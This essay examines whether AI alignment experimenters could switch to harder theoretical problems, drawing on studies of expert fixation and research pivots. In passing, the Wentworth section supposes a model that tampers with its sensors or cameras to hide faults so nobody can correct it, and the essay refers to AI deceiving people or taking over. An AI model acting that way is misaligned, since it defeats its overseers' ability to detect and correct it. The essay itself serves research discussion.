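Demski's fellows need philosophical skill because nobody has yet turned their questions into mathematics. MATS wants people who are willing to keep working on a problem when part of the work is finding the right way to formalise it. A definition of trust, for example, could lead to elegant theorems and still leave out what makes it dangerous to trust an AI system. No experiment will reveal the omission, and a proof checker will still accept the theorems.

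Leads of empirical research teams practice some skills similar to those theoretical work requires. They have to turn a worry such as "the model might deceive us" into a measurement, and a careless definition can ruin a year's work. They also learn to abandon projects. But they can usually test a rough version of an idea within weeks. Their sense of which ideas are promising may depend heavily on this quick feedback, so it may carry over poorly to work that lacks it.

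Yudkowsky argues that even the most talented people, if they excelled in a field with tight feedback loops, where everybody can quickly see which results are good, may not do equally great work without them. The lack of fast feedback also makes recruitment difficult, because talent is harder to recognise without it.

The objection applies more strongly to some theoretical work than to the rest. Mathematicians also get fast feedback when a colleague finds a gap in a proof. UK AISI tries to use this by giving specialists well-defined problems. These specialists need mathematics but can rely on the institute's judgement about what is worth proving. Newcomers to agent foundations, or to a very small group, can't rely on others' judgement in this way. In its 2025 advertisement, ARC said it spent a significant part of its time deciding what to work on and wanted new members to help.

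UK AISI's approach reduces the taste a pivot requires, but somebody still has to choose and state the problems. If the institute's bet on debate fails, some of its theorems will address questions that no longer matter. One commenter on the institute's agenda, who doubts that debate will work, was glad that many of the smaller problems would be useful anyway.

### What graduate training does to reasoning

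Psychologists have long disagreed about whether learning to think well about one subject helps people think about others. Many teachers used to believe that studying Latin or geometry strengthened the mind in general. Early in the twentieth century, Edward Thorndike argued that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements, and most psychologists came to agree.

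Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett tested a more modest version of the old idea in *The effects of graduate training on reasoning* (1988). They gave reasoning problems to graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry. They compared first-year with third-year students, and also tested some students at the start of their training and again two years later. Testing the same students twice matters because third-year students might do better only because weaker students have dropped out.

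Some of the problems concerned science and others everyday life. One type tested statistical reasoning, such as explaining why a few baseball players have batting averages early in the season that nobody sustains for a whole year. The reason is that extreme results are more common in small samples. Another type tested whether students noticed alternative explanations. If a mayor credits his police chief with a fall in crime, a student should ask whether crime fell just as much in similar cities nearby. A third type tested conditional logic, which means working out what would show that an "if, then" rule had been broken.

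Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved statistical reasoning and the ability to spot alternative explanations. Students of psychology, medicine and law all improved at conditional logic. Chemistry students did not improve at any of these three skills, though they were about as able and as well taught as the others. The researchers attributed the difference to the rules each field teaches. Psychologists and doctors constantly deal with uncertain evidence and causes that are hard to separate, while chemists can more often isolate what they are studying.

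Alignment experimenters work in conditions more like a psychologist's. Their results are noisy, their human raters disagree, and a change in a model's behaviour can have several explanations. They probably do become better at judging evidence, and the study suggests that they would apply this ability to an unfamiliar subject. It gives no reason to think that they would get better at proofs, just as the chemists did not get better at statistics. People who want experimenters to be more useful on harder problems could therefore have them practise the skills those problems need, for instance by explaining how a hostile model would defeat each new method before they test it.

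These test questions are very different from research, however. A student who can explain a batting average in a few minutes might be hopeless at finding a new theorem. The students also chose their own fields. The study supports the claim that rules people can learn and apply will transfer, but it is much less clear whether taste consists of such rules.

No comparable test of alignment researchers seems to exist. The closest substitute is a set of scores that Critch gave to ten areas of AI research in 2020. His "educational value" score rates how much studying or contributing to an area might help a researcher who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe become more effective. He scored the helpfulness of each area's results separately. Five of the ten areas are enough to show the pattern.

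| Research area | Helpfulness of results | Educational value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 3/10 | 8/10 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6/10 | 7/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 |
| Preference learning (teaching AI what people want) | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness (keeping AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions) | 1/10 | 4/10 |

Critch ranked agent foundations highest because he thought it did the best job of questioning faulty assumptions. He valued interpretability for some surprising results, such as demonstrations that a system can be understandable without performing much worse. Out-of-distribution robustness had helped him think about how a whole society copes with change, but he doubted that most researchers in the area thought about it that way.

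Preference learning includes projects like the one on summarising Reddit posts. Critch expected companies to use preference learning results mainly to release products sooner, and he thought alignment research as then practised was valuable only for what it taught the people doing it. This is close to the claim behind the hedge, but his scores imply that preference learning is a mediocre way to learn to think about extreme risks from AI, and that someone with that goal should study agent foundations first.

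Critch called the scores "entirely subjective" and said he had made almost no allowance for other researchers' opinions. He also knew more about agent foundations than about the other areas, and his measure of educational value covers thinking about society and government as well as technical problems. The scores are one informed person's opinion from before the current generation of AI systems, and his reasons for them are more useful than the numbers.

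### How much theory the harder work needs

These doubts matter less if the harder work is itself mostly experimental, as Cotra came to believe. She expects the vast majority of the technical work needed to stop AI systems from taking over to be empirical, both in hours worked and in credit for the result. Among researchers who share her picture of the problem, she tends to be more excited about experimentalists than theorists. She is sceptical of most theoretical alignment research except ARC's, and acknowledges a large conflict of interest there because she is married to its founder.

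One critic replied that theorists had discovered the problem and worked out why it was hard. Cotra agreed that this early work mattered a great deal, but said she was talking about the work that remained. She compared these theorists to founders who own about 10% of a company once it has grown large. She was less impressed by theoretical attempts to solve the problem, including much of the work associated with MIRI, than by the arguments that first drew attention to it.

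On this view, an experimenter would need to understand the danger well enough to choose different experiments, but would not need to become a mathematician. Cotra thinks much empirical safety work is less useful than it could be because the people doing it don't share her view of the problem and so work on less central difficulties. Changing their minds about which problems matter might take months, whereas Wentworth's physics education takes years.

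Defenders of experiment also appeal to the history of science. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot explained the limits on what such engines could do. Many other fields made little progress until someone found a way to measure what they were arguing about. Without new evidence, small mistakes accumulate. An argument with twenty independent steps, each 95% likely to be right, has only about a 36% chance of being right as a whole. Thinkers in fields without new evidence tend to split into schools around their founders and argue for decades, however intelligent they are. Einstein's theories of relativity, the usual counterexample, built on generations of careful measurements.

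This history suggests that experimenters are more useful to theorists than the job advertisements imply, because they know how to find evidence that could settle an argument. It is also a reason not to move most of them into pure theory, where many might spend their remaining years developing detailed theories that are wrong.

Neither argument fully resolves the problem of a hard world. People could improve steam engines for a century because an exploding boiler killed only those nearby. In a hard world, the decisive failures appear only in systems too dangerous to experiment on, so researchers have to learn about those systems from weaker ones. Experiments can still help, but someone has to explain why a result from a weak, harmless model should hold for a strong, hostile one. Cotra's experimenters would need to make that argument well, even if they never proved a theorem.

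## Habits, selection and incentives that keep researchers in place

An experimenter who could learn to work on harder problems might still never try. People who take on such problems may leave the field early, so that few who remain ever cared about them. Those who remain may habitually return to familiar methods, and their employers and funders may pay for other work. A warning could redirect money within months, but it would probably change habits slowly, and it would not bring back people who had already left.

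### Who stays in the field

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), Wentworth imagines two newcomers with fresh computer science degrees and a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows even when people can't check, for instance because the model has tampered with their cameras. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate and, after the same few months, has some small but tangible results. He feels he is making progress, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him.

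Nobody in this story behaves badly. Funders can see that Bob is producing something, but they can't easily measure whether it will help humanity survive. Wentworth notes that the same process would operate even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

As a made-up example, suppose 200 people start on hard problems and 200 on easy ones, and each year half of the first group and a tenth of the second leave. After three years, 25 people are still working on hard problems and about 146 on easy ones. About 85% of the remaining researchers now work on easy problems, even though nobody has changed their mind.

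We can infer little about Bob from this kind of selection. He has never tried a hard problem, so there is no reason to think he would refuse one. Alice has tried one, and she knows more than Bob about why it is hard. If a warning came with money and a more promising approach, she might be one of the best people to call, but she would not be included in a count of current alignment experimenters.

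One reviewer of the essay replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability, though the reviewer accepted that streetlighting is sometimes a problem. One problem may be ten times as important as another, but if a year's work has a 1% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of solving the other, the less important problem is the better choice. This is mildly encouraging for the hedge, because someone who really weighs importance against tractability will reconsider after a warning that solving the easier problem won't help. But a warning makes hard problems more important without making them easier. Bob might look for a tractable approach to them, find none, and reasonably follow Alice into governance.

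Leo Gao, who has worked on interpretability at OpenAI, was sympathetic to the charge of streetlighting but didn't think this meant the whole field had gone astray. He thought most work in any field is bad, partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway. He estimated that at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, are useless for building general AI, yet AI has advanced alarmingly fast. Wentworth agreed that most work is bad in every field, but said that in alignment the bad work is also the most popular. Gao replied that popularity had been a poor guide in AI too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and almost nobody noticed an early paper on how models improve with scale.

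If Gao is right, the average researcher's choice of problem doesn't matter much. A pool of 600 might contain 30 people who would do well on harder problems, and the hedge would depend on whether those 30 were still in the field and could get paid to switch.

Wentworth thinks selection begins before anyone chooses a project. He says most recent recruits came through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He thinks these clubs mostly attract fairly typical science and engineering students, who lack the skill to see a way into the hardest problems. One reviewer replied that he is wrong about the technical backgrounds of MATS fellows. Neither gave figures. Counting the fellows' degrees and earlier research jobs would settle that dispute, but it wouldn't show how much skill the work requires.

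### Turning away from a hard problem

Wentworth also sees individual newcomers drift towards easier problems, so he doesn't think selection explains everything. His third character, Carol, starts on the same problem as Alice. She notices that a model which tampers with its sensors can hide a fault completely, so nobody can correct it or train against it. She briefly wonders whether people could manage without relying on the sensors. Wentworth considers this the first time she thinks about the real problem. Within seconds she sees she has no idea where to start, and she reflexively goes back to something easier.

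Carol justifies her work afterwards. She may add a simplifying assumption and claim that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that solving the easier version is useful marginal progress, or that her work is only meant for near-term AI systems, which will then help with the harder problems. Most often, according to Wentworth, she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

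The hedge is less likely to work for Carol than for Bob. Wentworth expects that if someone argued her out of one justification for her work, she would soon offer another. A warning might therefore lead her to justify the same work differently.

His evidence is his impression of the people he talks to. *The Field of AI Alignment* includes an apology for speculating about what other researchers are thinking, and it assumes that most of the field is streetlighting. The theory is also hard to test by asking people, because some of Carol's justifications could be correct. For example, making early AI systems safe enough to help align later ones is a serious plan, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a researcher believes in it for good reasons or adopted it to avoid something harder.

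Other people in the field have different impressions. One commenter thought flinching was much less common than never asking what it would take for superintelligent AI to go well. This commenter had met extremely smart people, probably very good at hard problems, who hadn't thought much about which solutions would help. If that is the usual problem, a good conversation might fix it. Another commenter found that experimenters are often willing to discuss whether their work might fail, and even to change direction. A third person described explaining the main obstacles to tens or hundreds of newcomers, who apparently never learned to avoid them. These observers may have met different people, or judged similar people differently, and none reported a count.

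### Experiments on expertise and fixation

Psychologists have measured a related failure, the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution stops people from finding a better one. In 1942, Abraham Luchins gave people a series of puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all solvable by the same long method. Most of them then missed a much shorter method on the next puzzles. On a puzzle that only the shorter method could solve, 64% of them failed, compared with 5% of people who hadn't practised the long one.

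Luchins's subjects had only a few minutes' practice. In *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested whether years of expertise have the same effect. They showed 34 strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One took five moves and used the smothered mate, a famous trick in which a player sacrifices the queen to make an enemy piece block its own king's escape. The other was less familiar but took only three. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. Players who missed it then saw the same position with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only this altered position.

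| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the short mate with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | – |
| 6 international masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| 11 masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| 11 candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| 8 class A players | 2 | – | 63% |
| 8 class B players | 1 | – | 13% |
| 8 class C players | 0 | – | 0% |

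All the strong players were able to find the short mate, but most missed it because of the familiar one. The familiar mate reduced their success to roughly that of players three standard deviations weaker, who would have almost no chance of beating them in a game. Twelve other experts who saw both mates predicted on average that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one, but none did. A research lead may be similarly overconfident that her team would notice a better approach.

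The groups were small, and the 50% for international masters is three people out of six. But the strongest players were also the least fixated in a second experiment with four more ordinary problems, where grandmasters and international masters found the best move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. Bilalić and colleagues concluded that the way to avoid inflexibility is more expertise. If alignment is similar, senior researchers could be better than moderately experienced ones at seeing past their usual methods, at least within their own field.

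The fixated players didn't know they were fixated. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, reports that candidate masters working on the same position said they were looking for a shorter solution, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the smothered mate. The effect also persisted when the position was altered to remove that familiar solution. Experts who had first seen the original position took 78 seconds to find the short mate, while equally strong players who saw only the altered version took 37. So an alignment researcher who sincerely says she has considered the alternatives may not have considered them well.

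People seem much more likely to abandon a familiar approach when it visibly fails. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 club players who had no official rating. In one problem the familiar move was good but not the best, and 8 of the 17 players in each group chose it. In three others it was a blunder, and no expert chose it. The comparison uses only four positions, so some of the difference may come from the positions themselves.

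In the hard world, the usual training methods would look like a good but not the best chess move until the decisive failure, and about half of Sheridan and Reingold's experts stuck with a move like that. A warning that made the methods look like a blunder might quickly get most researchers to consider alternatives, but a few worrying results that someone could patch probably wouldn't.

The chess players had a better solution in front of them that they could find in a minute or two, but in alignment Carol may have none. The experiments show that familiar ideas can hide good alternatives, but they don't show how long people will persist with a problem when nobody knows whether it has a solution.

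The players also stayed within their own game, whereas a pivot is more like a change of rules. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg studied such a change by altering the rules of bridge. Deep changes caused more trouble for experts than for novices, but the experts still played the altered game better. An experimenter who moved into theory might likewise have more to unlearn than a beginner and still do better work. Other evidence about experts outside their own field is shaky. One study found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container, but a more careful replication found that people who had experience handling liquids were better at it.

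*Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (Dane, 2010) defines cognitive entrenchment as a high level of stability in how someone understands their field. Dane proposes that it depends on people's working environment and where they direct their attention, as well as on their expertise, so experts can avoid it. His argument is theoretical, but it suggests that alignment teams could try, for example, having experimenters regularly work on problems that their usual methods can't solve.

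Feeling like an expert may be enough to make people stubborn. Scientific American's *Why Too Much Experience Can Backfire* describes an experiment in which participants could stay with an investment fund that had done badly or switch to another. Those who felt like experts were less willing to switch, even though the feeling came from a general trivia quiz unrelated to investing. Researchers whose field treats them as authorities might also be reluctant to change direction, regardless of how much they know.

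### What employers and funders reward

Wentworth also imagines Sam, the head of an AI company, who wants to win the race to general AI but needs a safety strategy. Sam consults two thinkers. Eliezer believes that alignment is very hard and that racing is incompatible with it. Paul's views are more complicated, and a motivated reader could take them to support racing in some circumstances. Sam adopts Paul's views, and the version that spreads through his company is friendlier to racing than anything Paul believes. The names are obviously deliberate, but the story is an illustration, not an account of real meetings. The story works even if Sam is honestly worried about safety.

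A company like Sam's will hire people whose work makes sense if alignment is fairly easy. A researcher there who concluded that alignment is hard would be rejecting her employer's strategy as well as her own project. A reviewer who disliked most of Wentworth's essay agreed that AI companies have real incentives to think alignment is easy.

Gao, a company researcher, accepted in his comments that much of the field's work is streetlighting and that bad incentives are partly responsible, but he didn't think this ruled out good work. He listed several kinds of empirical research that might still matter, including interpretability and the study of why networks sometimes generalise well and sometimes don't. Another commenter blamed hiring. He or she argued that companies select good engineers because their safety research is engineering-heavy, and that these engineers can make quick progress on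 problems someone else has set without thinking much about which direction to take. This resembles the preference for Iterators that MATS Research found among employers. A private survey asking company researchers what they would work on if pay and job security were equal everywhere would be much better evidence than a few comments.

Pay is likely to matter too. The leading AI companies generally pay far more than small nonprofits, partly in shares that employees may lose if they leave early. A warning wouldn't remove this cost, and the shares might be worth more than ever if AI systems were becoming much more capable at the time.

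Researchers who live on short grants are under pressure to show visible progress. One person who had left alignment complained that funders first said they were desperate for talent and two years later wanted tangible results in a few narrow areas. This person wanted funders to back individuals instead of projects, and to tolerate "slow work", in which many small failures eventually add up to something important. Another researcher thought almost all junior people focus on producing papers for too long. One good paper helps establish credibility, but this researcher would have changed course sooner if short grants hadn't required visible progress.

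Funders favor tangible results because they are at least some evidence of ability. If Alice had stayed, funders couldn't have told whether she was close to an insight or hopelessly stuck, and funding every such person for years would mean paying for a lot of work that led nowhere. The policy is reasonable for each grant, but it leaves the field with very few people on the hardest problems.

Incentives may also create habits. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* (Trinh, 2019) proposes that pressure to perform makes experts less flexible because they focus on demonstrating their competence, and that humility and a desire to learn can reduce this effect. The data come from a small sample. If the proposal is right, a researcher who has spent ten years proving herself with quick results may keep pursuing them after funders stop asking for them.

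But not all rewards favour easy problems. Researchers can gain respect from people who expect alignment to be hard by presenting a new difficulty. The researchers who identified the obfuscated arguments problem found a way for debate to fail, and others have built on their result. Carol could have earned some credit by writing up her difficulty with the sensors. But people can earn this credit without getting past the difficulty they describe, so the reward might produce many well-explained obstacles and few attempts to overcome them.

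### Whether theorists are any more flexible

Gao compared Wentworth's dismissal of empirical alignment research with an earlier dismissal of neural networks. Many researchers in language and vision used to insist that networks learned only surface patterns and that making them larger was no progress towards real understanding. Gao thinks the networks were shallow in some ways, and to some extent still are. But scaling them up led to enormous progress, and the approaches that aimed more directly at general intelligence did no better, so useful work on a hard problem doesn't always appear to address its hardest part.

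*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* applies the same history to Christiano's mathematical research. It argues that basically all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, and that people will probably align these systems the same way. The history is a good reason to distrust confident dismissals of unglamorous methods, but it is weaker evidence that those methods will work for alignment. Anyone could see from a language model's output that it had improved, but in a hard world people can't trust an alignment method's apparent success.

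Gao thought that the sceptics had grudgingly accepted that neural networks were important progress. Another commenter doubted this and said that many linguists had hardly changed their minds. If so, years of increasingly capable models did not persuade them.

The third experiment by Bilalić and colleagues shows how people can keep rejecting an idea after their good reason for rejecting it no longer applies. The experiment used twelve chess players who specialised in one line of play. In the first position, a well-known plan worked. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square and the plan failed, and every player rightly rejected it. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but other changes had made the plan good again. Only four players chose it, all of them grandmasters, and most of the others mentioned it but discarded it. A theorist who had sound reasons to dismiss experiments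 on small networks could make the same mistake about experiments on large ones.

Some of Wentworth's comments sound entrenched. He said the writing on AI control seemed to him to have no real model of the problem behind it. He expected his critique to lead almost nobody to do anything useful, because the people attracted to control would first have to think in an entirely different way. A critic complained that theorists keep repeating their general objection to empirical work without engaging with its details, and sometimes apparently without reading the papers. An organiser of ILIAD, the theory conference that Wentworth had praised, called blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly and expected any success for theory to come through engaging with ordinary experimental work.

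But Wentworth said that interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have, and he thought researchers in singular learning theory were headed in a useful direction. Nobody knows whether theorists are more entrenched than experimenters on average. But theorists see their ideas visibly fail less often, and visible failure is what freed Sheridan and Reingold's experts, so a theorist with a mistaken idea may keep it longer.

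### Telling selection from habit

Selection and habit both lead to a field full of people working on easier problems. Under selection, the mix of work shifts only because people like Alice leave, since people like Bob never change, whereas under habit, people like Carol stay and move to easier problems. To tell which is happening, a funder or fellowship programme could follow everyone who entered in a given year, including those who left, and have independent judges rate the difficulty of each project without knowing who did it or when. Published papers alone wouldn't be enough, because Carol turns back from a harder idea within seconds and might never write it down. The programme would also need regular notes on what its fellows had considered and abandoned.

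To find out how much incentives matter, a funder could take a group of experimenters who say they want to work on harder problems and give a randomly chosen half three years of secure pay, with no requirement to publish. If far more of the funded half took up such problems and stayed with them, money and job security had been holding people back. If most of the funded half soon returned to their old kind of work, the funder would have to ask whether they had seriously tried and found no way to start, as Alice did, or had given up at once. The funder could also offer the same terms to people who had left the field after working on hard problems. If many returned, the pool of people available to work on these problems would be larger than a count of current researchers suggests.

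## What happens when scientists in other fields change direction

Nobody has run such a trial with alignment researchers, but economists have studied what happens to the work of scientists in other fields when they change direction. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 with their authors' recent previous work. The further a paper was from that work, the less likely it was to become one of the most cited in its field.

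### Measuring the distance

Hill and colleagues infer what a paper is about from the journals it cites. They count how often a researcher's papers from the previous three years cite each journal, and do the same for the new paper. If **a** is the list of old counts and **b** the list of new ones, then

pivot size = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 when they have the same proportions and 0 when they have no journal in common.

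Suppose an experimenter's recent papers cite a machine-learning journal 40 times and a statistics journal 30 times. Her new paper cites the statistics journal 3 times and a logic journal 4 times. Multiplying the old and new counts for each journal and adding the products gives 40 × 0 + 30 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 90. The length of the old list is √(40² + 30²) = 50, and the length of the new one is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The similarity is 90 / (50 × 5) = 0.36, so the pivot size is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. If her new paper had cited only the logic journal, the pivot size would have been 1. For a paper with several authors, Hill and colleagues average the authors' pivot sizes.

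Three researchers who published on COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate different pivot sizes. One had worked on bat viruses and a related coronavirus, and their COVID-19 paper had a pivot size of 0.18. Another moved from HIV and influenza vaccines to a COVID-19 vaccine, a pivot of 0.51. The third moved from mathematical models of urban crime to models of the disease's spread, a pivot of 0.95.

Ordinary papers have fairly large pivots by this measure, averaging about 0.5 when a researcher stays in the same broad field and about 0.7 when they enter a new one. An empirical alignment researcher who moved into AI control would probably keep citing much of the same literature. One who moved into agent foundations would cite logic and decision theory instead, and might score close to 1.

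### The size of the penalty

Hill and colleagues call a paper a hit if it is among the 5% most cited for its field and year. According to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?*, 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. On average, papers with the smallest pivots got about 30% more citations than the norm for their field and year, and those with the largest got about 55% fewer. High-pivot papers did even worse at the top of the citation distribution, which matters if progress on a hard problem depends on a few exceptional ideas.

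These figures leave out work that no journal accepted. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints, which are papers posted online before publication. Within five years, journals had published nearly all of those with the smallest pivots but only about two-thirds of those with the largest. If the 2.2% hit rate applies to the published two-thirds, only about 1.5% of all preprints with the largest pivots become hits.

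Patents show the same pattern. Companies often decide what their inventors work on, so the penalty doesn't seem limited to academics who choose to change direction. It also extends beyond citations, since a company's share price reacts less favourably on the day the company receives a high-pivot patent.

Some of the gap might arise because weaker researchers change direction more often, and their papers would do worse even if they didn't pivot. Hill and colleagues therefore also compared papers by the same researcher. In one sample, an increase in pivot size from 0 to 1 was associated with a hit rate 7.5 percentage points lower across all papers, but only 4.1 points lower among papers by the same person. In another sample, the figures were 7.8 and 5.3. Differences between researchers thus explain about a third to a half of the penalty, and the rest remains in comparisons of the same person's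 papers. Physics World reports that an individual's low-pivot work was 2.1% more likely to be a hit and high-pivot work 1.8% less likely. These are presumably percentage points, because they add up to about the same four-point gap.

Dividing 2.2 by 7.4 gives a crude estimate that researchers retain about 0.3 of their productivity after the largest pivots, though the within-researcher comparison suggests that this is too low. The loss is smaller for less extreme moves. Hill and colleagues estimate that entering a new broad field lowers the chance of a hit by about 40%.

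### Learning costs and unfamiliar names

A newcomer's paper may get few citations because it is worse, or because nobody in the new field knows the author. C. Brandon Ogbunu, a biologist at Yale who has published on prisons and COVID-19, thinks both happen. In Undark's *The Many Perils of the ‘Pivot Penalty’* (2025), he accepts that part of the penalty comes from the difficulty of learning a new subject. But he also sees it as evidence that scientists reward familiar names and networks, and he thinks universities should hire and promote people for their willingness to explore.

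The hedge is less likely to work if Ogbunu's first explanation is the main one. A correct theorem about AI systems is useful even if few people cite it, as long as the right people notice it, and a theory community of a few dozen can read most of what its members write. But a newcomer who hasn't learned enough can't prove the theorem in the first place.

One test by Hill and colleagues helps to separate these explanations by comparing papers that the same author published in the same journal. The hit rate fell by 3.1 points in this comparison, instead of 4.1. Reputation and choice of journal therefore seem to explain about a quarter of the penalty that remains when a researcher's own papers are compared. They may explain more, because two papers in one journal can still have quite different readers, and an author may be well known to only one group.

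The penalty has also grown in 88% of scientific fields. One possible reason is that newcomers to a mature field have more to learn each decade. If so, a young field such as alignment theory might be easier to enter than these averages suggest, though the mathematics it uses is old and extensive.

### Researchers whose earlier work turned out to be unsound

Most scientists who pivot choose to, often because they have found something more interesting. In a hard world, alignment experimenters would move because their old approach had failed. The study's closest parallel is the researchers who had relied on papers that journals later retracted.

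Hill and colleagues found 13,455 retracted papers and 164,988 researchers who had cited one of them before its retraction. They excluded anyone who had written a retracted paper, because the retraction might have directly harmed that person's career. They compared the remaining researchers with 162,793 others who had cited different papers from the same journals and years and had been publishing at a similar rate. They measured how much each group's work changed after the retraction. If both groups changed in the same way, the retraction probably wasn't the cause.

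They did the same on a smaller scale with a well-known psychology project that repeated 100 published studies and failed to reproduce the results of 64. The affected researchers here were those who had repeatedly cited one of those 64.

| Affected researchers | Number | Change in pivot size | Change in hit rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited a retracted paper at least once | 164,988 | +0.025 | −0.4 |
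| Cited a retracted paper more than once | 18,505 | +0.037 | −0.7 |
| Repeatedly cited a psychology study that failed to replicate | 843 | +0.014 | −1.5 |

Scientists change direction very little after a retraction. The average increase in pivot size is about an eighth of the increase that goes with entering a new broad field, which is about 0.2. The response is small partly because citing a paper once is a weak form of reliance, and researchers who had cited the retracted paper more often moved further. The average could also reflect a few people who moved a long way and many who carried on as before. Either way, learning that earlier research was unsound did not lead most of these scientists to enter a new field.

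The fall in the hit rate is large for such a small move. Dividing the 0.4-point fall by the 0.025 move implies that moving across the whole scale would lower the hit rate by 16 percentage points, about four times the penalty within a researcher's ordinary work. A fall that large is impossible, because even papers with the smallest pivots are hits only 7.4% of the time. For the psychologists, the same method gives a fall of more than 100 percentage points, though this estimate is very imprecise. The more likely explanation seems to be that the bad news also did harm in other ways. Researchers may have lost months of work built on the false result, and their whole area may have become less popular. It is also possible, though it seems less likely, that the first small steps away from familiar work lower the hit rate more than later ones.

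This is a reason for caution about the hedge, because someone who leaves a failed research programme loses some of what they built there, on top of the usual difficulties of changing direction. An alignment researcher would lose more than most of these scientists did, since if alignment turns out to be hard, that would discredit the field's main method and not just one paper she had cited.

### The rush into COVID-19 research

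The pandemic shows how scientists respond to an urgent problem that everyone can see. A search of titles and abstracts found about 95,500 papers on COVID-19 published in 2020. According to Physics World, the analysis compared 83,000 of them with 2.63 million other papers from that year.

These papers were too new to have many citations, so Hill and colleagues scored each one by how often papers in its journal had become hits over the previous two decades. COVID-19 papers appeared in better journals than other papers did, but this advantage shrank as pivot size grew, and the pivot penalty cancelled most of the advantage. The coronavirus specialist therefore gained more from the urgency than the crime modeller did. The advantage may also reflect demand more than quality, because editors badly wanted papers about the pandemic.

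The penalty was less uniform across fields for COVID-19 papers. Larger pivots were associated with lower scores in about 60% of fields, compared with about 90% for papers on other subjects. Many fields produced few COVID-19 papers, so part of this difference could be noise. It could also mean that some kinds of expertise were useful straight away, as one would expect of epidemic modelling or experience running clinical trials.

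In more than four-fifths of fields, scientists who published on COVID-19 were further into their careers and had stronger records than colleagues who worked on other things. They were also less likely to cite a grant for the work. Grants usually pay for a particular project, so many of these scientists must have started before any funder had paid them to. An established professor with a secure salary can do that more easily than an alignment researcher on a one-year grant.

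### Remedies that left the penalty in place

People who hope alignment researchers would adapt unusually well can point out that many are young, work in teams, and would get help and money after a warning. Hill and colleagues checked whether any of these removed the penalty.

Younger researchers did not consistently face a smaller penalty for changing direction. One comparison showed a slightly smaller penalty for them, but another, among researchers with the same recent output, showed the largest penalty in the first three years of a career. The penalty also persisted in large teams, in teams with new co-authors, and in work with grant support. A substantial penalty remained in a statistical model that accounted for all these factors together.

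Large teams and teams with new members produced more hits at a given distance, though the hit rate still fell as the distance grew. An experimenter who moved into theory with a new mathematical colleague might therefore do better than one who moved alone, but the two of them would probably do worse than a similar pair who already worked in the area.

Dashun Wang, who co-wrote the study, told Physics World that changing direction appears to put researchers at a disadvantage "at least initially". He advises researchers to anchor their new work in the conventions of either their old field or the new one. He also suggests that institutions give these researchers protected time and money, and pair them with established people in the new field.

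The data offer only limited support for this advice. Successful papers tend to combine mostly conventional sources with a few unusual ones, and high-pivot papers tend to lack the conventional part. But when Hill and colleagues compared papers that were about equally conventional, the pivot penalty hardly changed. New co-authors didn't remove the penalty either, so pairing someone with a specialist may help without solving the problem. The study didn't test protected time experimentally, so its effect is unknown.

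A recommendation from someone in the new field may make it easier to enter. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) looks at people who apply for a doctorate in a new subject. Even this early in their careers, they were at a disadvantage in admissions. There was suggestive evidence that a recommendation from someone who published in the new subject removed about three-quarters of this disadvantage. But the switchers who got in were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to do exceptional work. Alignment theorists could help promising experimenters get jobs by vouching for them, but would still have to teach them.

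### Where alignment might differ

The penalty compares work in the new field with other work in that field. For a researcher in a hard world, the value of her old work also matters. If the largest pivots cut the chance of a hit from 7.4% to 2.2%, a hit in the new area has to be worth about 3.4 times as much as one in the old area to compensate. That is hard to achieve in ordinary science. But if the old methods can't align very capable AI, even a widely cited paper about them may be worth almost nothing for that purpose, and a mediocre theorist could be more useful than an excellent experimenter.

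*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) reports that US scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues found it harder to get funding after relations between the two countries worsened. Those who stayed close to their earlier topics lost more funding than those who moved further away. The scientists chose whether to move, so those who did may have been better placed to raise money anyway. The result also concerns only funding, so it doesn't show that their new research was as good as the old.

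The long-run results of a pivot are also unclear. Hill and colleagues compare each paper with the researcher's previous three years of work, so someone who moved five years ago and stayed now counts as making small pivots. Her later successes raise the hit rate of low-pivot papers instead of counting in favor of the original move. The penalty therefore mostly reflects how the first few papers after a pivot do. Those papers might matter little if alignment researchers had ten years after a warning, but might be all they produced if they had three.

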